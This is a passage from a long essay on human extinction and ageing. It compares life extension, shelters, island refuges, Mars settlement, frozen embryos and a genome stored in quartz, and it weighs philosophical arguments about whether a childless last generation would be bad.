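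A gene falls between the two. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, and mutation loses a little more, so one birth doesn't fully make up for one death. Growiec and Prettner represent this by raising (1 + b) to a power between 0 and 1. If that power is one half, consumption in fifty years has a weight of 74 per cent for a gene in the first row.

From this they derive their paradox, that ignoring the danger and admitting it both lead to underinvestment. People who come to believe that extinction is likelier will save less and care less about projects whose benefits come late, including projects to prevent extinction. They allow an exception for people who believe a particular measure will work, who can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

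That exception covers a lot of ground, since lowering the risk is the whole point of prevention. The model holds M fixed and doesn't let anyone pay to reduce it. Its formulas can still show what a reduction would be worth. Suppose that consumption is constant, individual mortality is 1 per cent a year, and some measure cuts extinction risk by a tenth. The gains, in years or days of expected consumption, are these:

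| When the cut applies | Dynasty, risk 0.1% | Dynasty, risk 1.1% | Selfish person, risk 0.1% | Selfish person, risk 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year only | 37 days | 37 days | 3 days | 19 days |
| One year, fifty years from now | 35 days | 21 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| Every year for ever | 111 years | 10 years | 0.8 years | 2.6 years |

So the paradox holds for dynasties when the protection comes late or lasts for ever. It disappears when the protection works at once, which is Thorstad's result in years instead of centuries. For a selfish person, a proportional cut is instead worth more when the danger is greater, because extinction then makes up more of that person's total risk of dying. The same is true for someone who cares only about the people now alive. The dynasty still values every one of these cuts more than the selfish person does.

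Even where the paradox holds, it may not matter much in practice. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of about 33 per cent a year in experiments on individuals, and about 5 per cent in models of whole economies. Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century comes to roughly 0.18 per cent a year, even if all of it is extinction risk. Adding that to a 5 per cent discount rate would hardly change how much anyone saves.

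Other simplifications matter more. Real people age, so a constant risk of death fits a ninety-year-old badly. The birth rate is fixed, though people who expected extinction might have fewer children. The dynasty's sum also becomes infinite if its population grows faster than extinction risk discounts it. At the UN's 2025 rates, this happens for any extinction risk below about 0.8 per cent a year. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge the problem and expect other sources of impatience to remove it. Their calculation for humanity as a whole also mistakenly credits everyone alive in a given year with a newborn's entire expected life. This counts most people many times over but doesn't change the long-run discount rate.

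The most important assumption here is moral. Births offset deaths in the model because the dynasty gets the same satisfaction from a descendant's consumption as from an ancestor's, even though the ancestor gets nothing from the descendant's consumption. People who argue over ageing disagree about whether births really make up for deaths, and the model assumes from the start that they do.

### Why almost nobody calls it a catastrophe

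Unlike deaths from an asteroid strike, deaths from ageing are spread out over time. Growiec and Prettner open their paper with the remark that "we had better not all die on the same day". Spreading deaths out keeps hospitals open and leaves someone to bring up the children. It also makes large death tolls seem normal. The world had 58.4 million deaths in 2019 and 69.7 million in 2021, at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. The UN expects slightly more in 2032, 70.1 million, even without a pandemic, because the population will be larger and older.

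But timing can't be the whole explanation. Imagine a poison in the water that kills one person in fifty every year, at random, while births keep the population steady. Society could cope with this indefinitely, and no single year would stand out, but people would still call it a catastrophe when they found the poison.

Unlike the poison, old age mostly doesn't kill the young. The UN expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at 80 or over, compared with 17 per cent in 1995. A death at 90 after a full life is sad in a different way from the death of a child, which explains much of people's calm about ageing. But this applies to only some deaths, and nearly 5 million children under five died in 2023. What counts as a full life also depends on what people are used to. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026)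 puts global life expectancy at under 30 around 1800, though childhood deaths greatly lowered that average. If people normally stayed healthy until 150, a death at 80 would seem early.

Another reason people give for accepting ordinary ageing is that children, institutions and unfinished work carry on. Members of a dynasty can think this way about their heirs, and Schell's idea of a common world is a richer version of the same thought. Writers who liken an AI takeover to one generation succeeding another also rely on it. It explains well why ageing is no catastrophe for humanity, but it doesn't show that the dead lose nothing. A government that killed everyone on their fortieth birthday and arranged a birth to replace each of them would be committing an atrocity, even though the population, the universities and the orchestras would continue.

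People may also stay calm because they think nothing can be done about ageing. For now they are mostly right. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* describes research on people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. If life expectancy had kept rising as it did in the early twentieth century, someone born in 1980 could have expected to live to 100, but the gains have slowed. Still, an asteroid that nobody could deflect would be a catastrophe. Whether a death is avoidable affects whom we blame and where we spend money, but not how bad the death is for the person who dies. This reason for staying calm would also disappear if an effective treatment for ageing appeared.

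Part of the reason people don't call ageing a catastrophe is surely that they use the word for a sharp break from what they expected, and everyone expects their grandparents to die. There are also good reasons to think ageing is less bad than an asteroid that kills everyone, since the species continues and most of the dead had long lives, but neither reason shows that the loss is small.

### Life extension as a goal of its own

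Advocates of life extension think people have persuaded themselves to accept an enormous loss. *Humanity and Individuals in Life Extension*, an essay on the advocacy site Lifespan.io, blames the habit of treating humanity like a football club. After a couple of decades a club has new players and managers, so its supporters are really cheering for a name. The writer considers this harmless in football, but thinks people who say humanity will carry on without them are also attached to a name, which passes to new people as others die. The writer's great-grandfather and his family, for example, are gone, although their genes and surname survive.

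On this view only individuals have hopes and feelings, so the good of humanity can only be the good of its members. This leads easily to the claim that death from ageing is as great a loss as a mass killing. The truth of that claim depends on how much life the dead would otherwise have had. Measured against a normal span of 80 years, someone killed at 31 loses 49 years and someone who dies of old age at 80 loses none. If people who didn't age would live to 1,000, the losses are nearly the same, at 969 years and 920.

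The obvious objection is that nobody could have lived to 1,000, so nobody lost those years. Advocates can fairly reply that we judge the harm done by an unstoppable asteroid by comparing it with a world that has no asteroid, and ask why old age should be treated differently. A better objection is that the extra years might be worth less than the first eighty. Someone who has brought up children and finished a career may have less to lose from dying than someone who has done neither, though this is hard to know because no one has lived to 200. Even if the losses are equal, ageing is not as wrong as a massacre, because nobody is doing the killing.

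The essay answers several other objections, not always well. It dismisses worries about overpopulation and stagnation because it considers the good of the species vague and impossible to measure, but overpopulation, at least, can be measured. If all deaths had stopped in 2025 and births continued as the UN projects, there would be about 14.8 billion people in 2075 instead of a little over 10 billion. That would be a serious strain, but it would build up over decades.

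Some critics worry about the people who would never be born if the old stayed alive. The essay answers that every choice of partner prevents countless possible people from existing, and that none of them exists to complain. That doesn't answer an impersonal view, but one that adds up years of good life has no clear reason to prefer turnover. If the Earth can support ten billion people at a time, over 800 years it can hold ten billion people who live 800 years each, or ten successive generations of ten billion who live 80 years each. Both come to eight trillion years of life. Anyone who prefers the ten generations needs another reason, such as the fresh ideas of the young or the value of giving more people a chance to live.

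The essay also tells readers who care about humanity not to leave it by dying, because the dead cannot help humanity or know whether it survived. The point about helping is sound, but the point about knowing is weak, because a dying mother, for example, wants her children to do well, not just to be told that they will.

According to the essay, saving individuals automatically saves the species, since the species exists as long as its members do. This is true for a while, but the species would still need some births to last, because even people who never aged could die in accidents. If each faced a risk of 0.05 per cent a year and nobody had children, half would be dead after about 1,400 years, and the last of today's eight billion would die after something like 46,000 years. That is a small fraction of the ten million years in Sagan's estimate.

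The two goals could also conflict outright. The essay concedes that if indefinite lifespans were certain to lead to extinction, people should give them up, because those now alive would die either way and might as well choose the option that doesn't doom humanity too. This argument treats the survival of the species as a tie-breaker, so it doesn't settle the harder case, in which the people now alive would gain centuries of life before the species ended.

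## Shelters, frozen embryos and stored genomes

Life extension would benefit the people now alive whether or not the species lasted. Other measures could bring the species through a catastrophe while saving almost nobody now alive. The best known is a shelter where a small group waits out the disaster and then repopulates the Earth. A bank of frozen embryos would preserve less than a shelter, and a genome written on a piece of glass would preserve even less.

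### Shelters and islands

The economist Robin Hanson (2007) observes in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that wars, plagues and some other disasters seem to follow a power law. The chance that a war kills more than s people is proportional to s^(−0.41), so wars that kill at least ten times as many people are only about 2.6 times as rare. If this holds for even the largest wars, most of the expected deaths from war come from the few that would kill a large part of humanity.

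Nobody has data on wars that kill nearly everyone, so Hanson has to guess what happens as the death toll approaches the whole population. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a strong enough disaster kills everyone, and in his illustrative figures the chance of this is roughly one in a thousand a year. If people differ widely in location, health and stored food, a disaster just strong enough to kill everyone in the first case kills only half of them, and the chance of one that kills everybody falls below one in three million. Shelters are of little use if people are equally vulnerable, because a disaster will rarely stop just short of killing everyone. If vulnerability varies, the number of survivors may end up close to the minimum needed for recovery, and a shelter could save enough extra people to reach it.

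He assumes that the minimum is a hundred people living near one another, since groups of about seventy seem to have settled Polynesia and the New World. He imagines secret rooms deep in a mine. A hundred people can't run an industrial economy, so he suggests filling the rooms with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, perhaps in rotation to keep their skills fresh. Once their descendants could grow as fast as early farmers did, they should regain today's population and wealth within 20,000 years. A lot depends on how soon that happens. By his figures, early hunter-gatherers took a quarter of a million years to double their numbers, and at that rate a hundred people would need more than three million years to become a million. (The first settlers of Polynesia must have multiplied much faster than that.)

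The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubts that many disasters are both large enough for a shelter to be needed and small enough for the people inside to survive. A shelter helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside live through it, and they can then do something for the recovery that survivors outside can't. Earthquakes are too small because rock breaks before enough strain builds up to cause a global disaster, even if the power law for earthquake sizes implies otherwise. Runaway AI could probably destroy the shelter too.

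The world also has many accidental shelters. Switzerland has bunker places for its entire population. American nuclear submarines typically carry over a hundred people and can stay under water for more than 90 days, although an all-male crew could not repopulate the world. More than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples live out of reach of most infections and don't need modern technology. Beckstead finds only two known dangers that might leave the people in a purpose-built shelter as the sole survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and cobalt bombs, which would spread long-lasting fallout but which nobody is publicly known to have built. He is a little more hopeful about shelters in a famine, when a hidden food store might escape both looters and demands to share it.

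Islands are a cheaper kind of refuge, because the sea already isolates them. Turchin and Green report in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that New Caledonia and American Samoa kept out the 1918 influenza by quarantine. Their ideal island is thousands of kilometres from any large settlement and has between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants, a mountain to climb in a tsunami and a good harbour. It preferably has no airstrip, since aircraft bring disease. They think only a few of Earth's roughly one million islands would be suitable.

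Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, compare whole countries and find that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu would be the most resilient if smoke or ash blocked the sunlight. New Zealand could feed itself, but its energy supply is precarious and it can't make many of the parts its machines need, so its society might still break down. In a University of Otago announcement, the researchers said they knew of no plan for such a catastrophe. For pandemics, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* ranks Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest on a score built from 14 indices.

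A refuge the size of a country protects many people now alive, and its government has ordinary reasons to pay for it. But Australia and New Zealand together hold only about 0.4 per cent of the world's population.

### A shelter for 4,000 people

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance this century of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. For a billion dollars, a government could build a shelter for 4,000 people, who would have a 50% chance of surviving and eventually repopulating the world. For the same money, it could improve disease surveillance and vaccines enough to cut the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth.

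| | Do nothing | Build the shelter | Pay for prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 8,000,000 | 7,999,998 | 7,200,000 |

The shelter has a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving 4,000 people, so it saves two lives in expectation, compared with 800,000 for prevention. Someone who counts only the people now alive should therefore choose prevention. The shelter reduces the chance of extinction five times as much, so someone who cares only about the survival of the species should build it. These numbers are invented, but any shelter's capacity limits how many people it can save.

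At $500 million per life, the shelter costs a hundred thousand times as much as saving someone with malaria nets. But if 500 trillion people would live in the future without extinction, the shelter preserves 250 billion of those lives in expectation, at less than half a cent each. With only 20 billion future lives to protect, as in the high-risk version of Thorstad's model, it still costs only $100 per life. Beckstead says more generally that shelters look expensive per life saved but might be cheap per future generation.

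Once the shelter exists, the two sides also disagree about how much prevention matters. Cutting the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth still saves 800,000 people in expectation, but it reduces the chance of extinction by only half as much as it would without the shelter, because the shelter would save the species half the time. People who care only about the species therefore have less reason to prevent eight billion deaths when there is a reliable backup.

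### How many people the species needs

Hanson's figure of a hundred people is at the low end of the estimates. *World ships* (2020), a review of designs for spacecraft on which people would live for generations, compares estimates ranging from under a hundred people to 44,000. Such a ship is a good model for a shelter whose occupants are the only survivors, because neither group can have children with outsiders.

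The anthropologist John Moore thought 80 to 150 people would be enough for a 200-year voyage. Marin (2017) simulated such a crew in *HERITAGE*, and it shrank to about a third of its original size, with about a fifth of those left inbred to some degree. In *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018), Marin and the physicist C. Beluffi found that a crew of 98 could last about 6,300 years if it followed strict rules. Close relatives may not have children together, and couples have more children when numbers fall and none when the ship is full. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because their simulation leaves out mutation and natural selection.

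The anthropologist Cameron Smith arrived at 14,000 to 44,000 people by setting much stricter requirements. He wanted 10,000 healthy people at the end of the voyage, and he expected at least one disaster on the way, with nowhere to flee to. In Live Science's *What's the minimum number of people needed to survive an apocalypse?*, he says that a population in the low hundreds could probably survive for many centuries, but he compares planning for the minimum to flying to New York with exactly enough fuel to reach the runway.

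The lowest figure cited is 22 people, which *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* reports as the minimum for a viable Mars colony. It comes from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), which counts a colony as stable if, for 28 years, its population stays at ten or more or quickly returns to ten. That criterion shows whether a research station will have enough staff, but it doesn't test whether a species can last.

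Conservation biologists have rules of thumb for how large a population a species needs. The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* explains the "50/500 rule", under which a species needs an effective population of at least 50 to avoid harm from inbreeding and 500 to keep its ability to evolve. The effective population is usually smaller than a head count, because not every individual breeds. American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* describes a proposal that nearly any species needs about 5,000 adults, though for the far more demanding aim of lasting one to ten million years. Other biologists have found little support for a single number.

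For a group in the hundreds, chance may be a greater danger than inbreeding. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a model of the Neanderthals' disappearance, inbreeding as harmful as it is in modern humans threatened populations that started at 50, but not the larger ones. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual replacement rate of 2.1 children per woman does not account for chance differences in family size, which can wipe out a small population even if its average fertility looks sufficient.

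Human ancestors may have come close to this. Smithsonian magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* reports an estimate that 98.7 per cent of them died out and that numbers stayed tiny for a remarkably long time. Chris Stringer, an outside expert, added the caveat "if accurately modeled". This doesn't settle how many people a shelter would need if it had to restart the species alone, but a few thousand, as in the example, looks sensible.

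### A settlement on Mars

A settlement on Mars could be a shelter that hardly any disaster on Earth would reach, and it would work without warning because people would already live there. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, is the best-known advocate of this kind of backup. Turchin and Green note that a good shelter on Earth could also protect people from most of the catastrophes they could survive in a temporary refuge on Mars. They allow exceptions for very large asteroids, several lethal pandemics at once, and irreversible extreme warming.

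A settlement on another planet is a backup only if it can survive without supplies from Earth. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, Salotti (2020) therefore calculates the minimum population from working hours instead of genetic diversity. He compares the working time settlers would need to stay alive with the working time they have. Larger groups do better because many people can share one object, which leaves less work for each person. A colony with enough genetic diversity could still die if it had too few people to repair the air supply.

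A Mars colony would offer people now alive less protection than a decent bunker. *Mars Colonization* cites an estimate that an off-world colony needs at least 5,000 people to survive in the long term, and expects that reaching this size would take decades from the first successful mission. The journey takes seven to nine months, so nobody could escape to Mars once a disaster had begun. Even a Martian city of a million would equal only about one 8,000th of Earth's current population, and by the time it could support itself, many of its inhabitants would have been born after the project started.

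### Frozen embryos

A group too small to avoid inbreeding could increase its genetic diversity by bringing frozen sperm, eggs or embryos. Marin finds that a bank of these would greatly help small crews. According to Beckstead, Vivos, an American company that sells places in private shelters, planned to include a "Cryovault" of sperm and eggs.

Hanson suggests that, with good enough technology, the minimum number of survivors could fall to a single fertile woman, whose children need not be related to her or to one another. He says that reducing the minimum from 1,000 people to ten would be like making the disasters fifty times rarer. His own power law gives a factor of about seven, which is still a large benefit from frozen storage.

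If nobody survives, frozen embryos could become people only with the help of machines. Embryos are usually kept in liquid nitrogen, which boils away unless somebody tops it up, so an abandoned bank would soon thaw. Smithsonian magazine's *In Case Humans Go Extinct, This Memory Crystal Will Store Our Genome* mentions a proposal to keep frozen animal cells in craters on the Moon. A human embryo stored there would still need a womb, and no one has yet grown a human embryo to birth outside a woman's body. Machines would also have to bring up the first children without any adults.

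If frozen embryos were successfully revived and raised after a catastrophe had killed everyone now alive, the species would not have permanently ended. Whether it had been extinct in the meantime depends on how extinction is defined. The line of descent would be unbroken, because the embryos had human parents, but for centuries there might be no one alive who had been born.

### A genome in a salt mine

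In September 2024, the University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on 'everlasting' memory crystal* announced a backup that contains no living cells. A team led by Peter Kazansky, a professor of optoelectronics, used very short laser pulses to write a human genome of about three billion letters into a small disc of fused quartz. The laser makes tiny structures inside the glass, and the orientation of each structure represents one of the four DNA bases. The disc is called a 5D memory crystal, after the three dimensions of space and two optical properties of each structure. According to Technology Networks' *5D Memory Crystal Could Preserve Human DNA for Billions of Years*, it stores data from Kazansky's own DNA and from the public reference genome. The work had not been peer reviewed at the time.

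The team says the crystal disc can survive for billions of years and withstand temperatures up to 1,000 °C, heavy impacts and cosmic radiation. The team keeps the disc in the Memory of Mankind archive, a time capsule in a salt mine at Hallstatt in Austria. Kazansky expects the mine to close naturally as the mountain shifts, which should protect the disc for millions of years but will also make it harder to find. The team engraved a picture key for finders who know no human language. It shows the chemical elements in DNA, the four bases, the double helix, a chromosome, and human figures modelled on those on the plaques that NASA sent out of the Solar System on the Pioneer spacecraft.

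The makers hope the disc could serve as a blueprint for bringing humanity back from extinction, "should science allow". The university says this is not yet possible. It cites the synthetic bacterium that Craig Venter's team made in 2010, but the bacterium's genome had only about a million letters, and the team put it into an existing cell.

The finder would also need a cell. In the University of Southampton's *Preserving DNA in everlasting memory crystals*, Kazansky explains that the key should show how to use the data "in a living but emptied donor cell". After extinction there would be no human egg cells to empty. An egg from another species might work, but cloning across species has worked only between close relatives, and in a billion years there may be no apes. The embryo would need a natural or artificial womb. The baby would then need years of care from someone who talked to it, and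 the disc contains no language for them to use.

One man's genome and a reference sequence also don't contain enough genetic diversity for a breeding population. The team could fix this fairly easily by storing more genomes. At two bits per letter, a genome takes up about 750 megabytes, and the largest crystals hold 360 terabytes. That is enough for some 480,000 genomes, with far more genetic diversity than any shelter could house.

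Kazansky also told Technology Networks that the technology might help reconstruct a person from stored genetic information, as "a form of information immortality". This confuses preserving the species with saving the people now alive. A child grown from Kazansky's genome would be like an identical twin born much later, with none of his memories, so storing his genome in the mine would not save him if everyone now alive died.

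### What has to survive

These measures carry different things across the catastrophe:

| Measure | Genome | Breeding population | Continuing culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island country | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small shelter | Yes | Perhaps | In part |
| Frozen embryos, no survivors | Yes | Only if someone raises enough of them | No |
| Southampton crystal | One man's, plus reference data | No | No |

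If everyone died tomorrow and only a human genome stored in an Austrian mine remained, hardly anyone would say that humanity had survived. On the biological test, a breeding population is enough for the species to survive, and Hanson is close to this view. He would first stock a shelter with what people need to return to hunting and gathering, because on a cosmic scale it hardly matters whether recovery takes a thousand years or a hundred thousand.

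That assumes science and industry would eventually come back. Drawing on the economic historian Joel Mokyr, Beckstead raises the possibility that modern technology depended on cultural habits that arose in Europe and might never have arisen anywhere else. If Mokyr is right, a shelter should contain people who have those habits. If a breeding population is enough, uncontacted peoples already provide much of the insurance at no cost. Turchin and Green think the inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean might carry on unchanged if the rest of humanity disappeared.

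In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick imagines the human population continuing without its culture. People live in discrete generations, each starting from scratch with no knowledge that the one before it ever lived. He says the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Finneron-Burns takes this loss to include people's connections with those who came before them and those who will come after.

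Growing people from the crystal would create one such break in human history. The first of them would have human brains but would have to start art and science afresh, as Frick's generations would, unless whoever raised them had also dug up our libraries. The same would be true of people born from frozen embryos. The hundred people in the mine would avoid this break because they would come out speaking a language and knowing what had happened, even if their grandchildren forgot most of it.

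Finneron-Burns counts reason, culture and flourishing as part of humanity. She tests her account on a case where only one man and one woman survive. They can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. The species still exists, but she thinks humanity is over. She concludes the same about a case where the species is as numerous as ever but every life is wretched.

Her verdict on the couple doesn't resolve the case of the hundred in the mine, who might rebuild. If they live as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years and their descendants then return to science, her definition doesn't settle whether humanity lasted all along, because of what those people could later become, or ended and came back. Under her definition, the crystal also seems able to bring humanity back, since the new people could reason and flourish and would in time have a culture, though not ours.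 Anyone who values Schell's common world has to require more than this, because new cities, books and institutions would not replace the ones that were lost.

The wretched case is also relevant to shelters. Marin and Beluffi's crew of 98 keeps the species going by letting the ship's managers decide, for more than six thousand years, who may have children and when. Frick holds that we have reason to want a flourishing humanity, not one that "grimly soldiers on". Living in a shelter run this way would be a hardship for a generation or two. If people lived this way permanently, humanity would pass the biological test but might fail both Frick's test and Finneron-Burns's.

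### Insurance that pays nobody now alive

Advocates of refuges mostly present them as insurance for the species and don't claim that they would save many lives. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015), Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra base their case for refuges on the lives of "countless future generations". Baum told Live Science that he would rather prevent a catastrophe, but that if one is coming, he wants "at least some population" to carry on. Turchin and Green describe survival as plan B and think that raising its probability by even one percentage point is worth considering.

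The comparison with insurance is fair if it means life insurance, which buyers never collect themselves but pay for because they care about someone who will outlive them. But the later generations wouldn't exist without the shelter. On a person-affecting view, they gain nothing from being brought into existence, so the shelter in the example is worth the two lives it saves and whatever comfort it gives to people now alive.

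If Schell was right that the living need successors, then knowing that humanity would probably go on is good for people today, even if the catastrophe never comes. A billion dollars is 12.5 cents per person, and many people might pay that for the comfort, though they would have to know about the shelter and believe it would work.

The harder objection is that the same money might protect the species better if spent on something else. Beckstead conjectures that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, or on producing food quickly in a global shortage, would do more than shelters to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The example assumes that the shelter has a one-in-two chance of making the difference, and the shelter beats prevention for the species only if that chance is above one in ten. If the true chance is one in fifty, prevention is better for both the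 species and the people now alive, so there is no conflict between them.

Few people would object to the crystal's cost. The team made it to demonstrate a way of storing data, and hopes to store the genomes of endangered animals and plants the same way. Those genomes are much more likely to be useful, because there will still be people to read them.

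## A last generation that has no children

A shelter could carry the species through a catastrophe in which nearly everyone dies. The species could also go extinct without anyone now alive dying early. Suppose the last baby is born tomorrow, everyone lives a full life, and the last human dies of old age about 120 years from now.

Philosophers use this case to find out what, if anything, is bad about extinction apart from the killing. It isolates that question less well than it seems to, because an end to births would also harm the living in several ways, and the amount of harm would depend on why the births had stopped.

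### Chosen or imposed

Everyone might decide against having children, or everyone might become infertile. Only infertility thwarts people's wishes. A couple who had planned a family and found that they couldn't have one would lose something important even if everybody else went on having children. The philosopher James Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, likens this disappointment to the dismay a generation would feel at being the last. Under universal infertility, many people would suffer both. (The sterilisation question that Schubert and colleagues put to the public has the same drawback.)

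A chosen ending is kinder, and people could reverse it for almost fifty years after the last birth, while some women were still young enough to have children. But it would also need near-unanimity, which the philosophical case simply assumes. If one person in 100,000 still wanted children, that would be 80,000 people, nearly twice the highest estimate of how many a spaceship would need to found a lasting population. They would have to find one another, but they would have the whole Earth to live on, and their children would probably want children too. A real campaign for voluntary extinction would either fail or have to stop the dissenters by force, and then it would no longer be voluntary.

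### Scheffler's infertile world

People accept ordinary ageing partly because others will outlive them. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks why that should matter so much.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler discusses two extinction scenarios in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the lives of other people after one's own death. London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* describes both. In one, you know that a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days after you die of natural causes. In the other, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, the whole species has become infertile. Your dismay at the meteor might be for your family and friends, whose lives it cuts short. Scheffler predicts that infertility, which cuts nobody's life short, would still cause "apathy, anomie, and despair", a phrase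 quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, and a widespread loss of confidence that many activities are worth doing.

Some activities would clearly suffer. A cancer treatment that is forty years away would have few patients, and there would be little point in planting oaks or founding a university. Scheffler thinks the damage would spread much further. In a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that in "a very specific sense" our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race. He means that the prospect of humanity disappearing soon would harm our ability to care about other things more than the prospect of our own deaths does.

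Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, points out a gap in this argument. In *The Children of Men* the present generation dies and no other follows it. Readers are reacting to both losses at once, so their horror doesn't show which is worse. Scheffler has compared a world where people die and have successors with one where they die and have none. To rank the losses, he would also need to ask whether we would prefer ordinary replacement or a world where the people now alive never age and nobody else is born. Many advocates of life extension would prefer the second. Hiller considers which we would prefer an empirical question and recommends that philosophers turn to social science.

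The predicted despair is also a guess, and it may be too gloomy. The value of cooking for friends, playing the cello or looking after a sick parent doesn't depend on later generations. People in an infertile world might turn to such things and have lives about as good as ours, while still being sorry that nobody would follow them.

A deeper problem is that humanity will end some day whatever we do. If life loses its value without successors, then the last generation's lives have little value. The generation before has successors, but their lives have little value, so its projects lead to nothing worthwhile either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, including ours. In *A good exit*, a paper on how the species should end, Toby Handfield reports that some of Scheffler's comments suggest we need an infinite line of descendants. Handfield thinks Scheffler doesn't need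 this claim. If our projects need only a long but finite future after our deaths, the loss affects only the last few generations. This reply seems right, though it makes the loss much smaller than Scheffler's language suggests.

On either version, the living suffer the loss. It is less clear whether they have to know about it. If only their belief in a future matters, a government could spare the last generation by broadcasting false news of births in a distant colony. Anyone who thinks this wouldn't prevent the loss must hold that people lose something when their projects fail, even if they never find out. The loss is probably smaller if the last generation chose to be the last, since its members have decided that they can do without heirs.

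### Someone has to be last

Lenman agrees that people want successors, and thinks this wish can be a central and virtuous part of a life. But he denies that early extinction is worse than late extinction from an impersonal standpoint. He argues that the stars will eventually go out, so some generation will have its projects cut short, and delaying the end only passes this misfortune to different people.

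A girl who dies at twenty would also have died eventually, but nobody thinks this makes her death all right. Lenman answers that a human life has a normal shape and the history of a species doesn't. Today will count as the childhood of the species if humans last for countless millennia, and as its old age if they disappear tomorrow, though today itself is the same in both cases. The tragedy of dying young, he writes, "has no obvious analogue in the career of our species as a whole".

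Handfield has a simple model that helps to check this. The wellbeing w of generation i is

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n),

where n is the number of generations that will ever live. Private goods, p, are those a generation produces and enjoys itself. Shared goods, s, come from later generations carrying on its projects. Suppose that every generation has 80 units of private goods and gains 5 more from each of the next four generations, if they exist.

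| Generation | Wellbeing if the tenth is the last | Wellbeing if the eleventh is the last |
|---|---|---|
| First to sixth | 100 each | 100 each |
| Seventh | 95 | 100 |
| Eighth | 90 | 95 |
| Ninth | 85 | 90 |
| Tenth | 80 | 85 |
| Eleventh | Never exists | 80 |
| Total | 950 | 1,050 |

Lenman is right that delaying extinction doesn't reduce the misfortune of coming last, since the final four generations miss out on 50 units between them whenever the end comes. But the eleventh generation raises the total by 100 units, 80 for its own members and 20 for the four generations before it. Someone who holds an impersonal view will say the later extinction is better because more people get to live, and Lenman's argument gives them no reason to leave those people out of the count.

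Even someone who does leave them out has a reason to continue. Four generations gain from the existence of the eleventh, and nobody who would have existed anyway loses. The eleventh generation has the misfortune of being last, but its members wouldn't otherwise have lived. Handfield points out that the same is true at every later stage, so person-affecting reasons always favour adding one more generation.

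Lenman admits that the timing of extinction would matter if human history had a goal that it would be tragic to miss, but he thinks very few people now believe in one. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett has a more modest idea, that extinction any time soon would leave important business unfinished. Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) develops this idea as an alternative to counting the welfare of future people. A complete theory of physics might be an example. If unfinished business is what makes extinction bad, the loss is to the project and not to anyone in particular, and much less would be lost if a childless last generation had just completed the theory than if it were halfway through. Once people had finished all the important business, they would have no reason of this kind to go on, and might even have a reason to stop. Handfield cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who says that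 many people think Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last two fights, and who seems to think that humanity could spoil its record in the same way.

### Who could complain

If everyone freely chose to be the last generation, it isn't obvious that anyone could object. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns uses Scanlon's contractualism to assess four possible answers: that extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, that it would end rational life and civilisation, that existing people would suffer pain or death, and that they would suffer psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, because neither possible people nor civilisation can reject a principle.

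For Finneron-Burns, then, the wrong lies entirely in what happens to the living. A freely chosen end that harms nobody isn't wrong. A company that knowingly released Schell's sterilising substance would wrong almost everyone on Earth, although it killed no one. If the same infertility came from a natural mutation, people would suffer just as much but nobody would have wronged them. (Her question is when extinction is wrong, and something can be very bad without being anybody's fault.)

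Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought almost the opposite. He saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He wanted as much happiness as possible, so for him the loss was all the happy lives that possible people would have had. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) note in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Finneron-Burns, Frick and Scanlon all reject this view because they hold that nobody can have an interest in being brought into existence. Anyone who agrees with them still has to answer the arguments that Karnofsky's utilitarian used against the idea that adding lives is neutral.

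Kaczmarek and Beard also have an objection that Finneron-Burns can't dismiss so quickly, because here they grant that a wrong needs a victim. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, they argue that the victims are the dead. Earlier generations gave up lives, limbs and livelihoods for the good of posterity. If the living unanimously ended the species, they would make those sacrifices less worthwhile and so wrong the people who made them.

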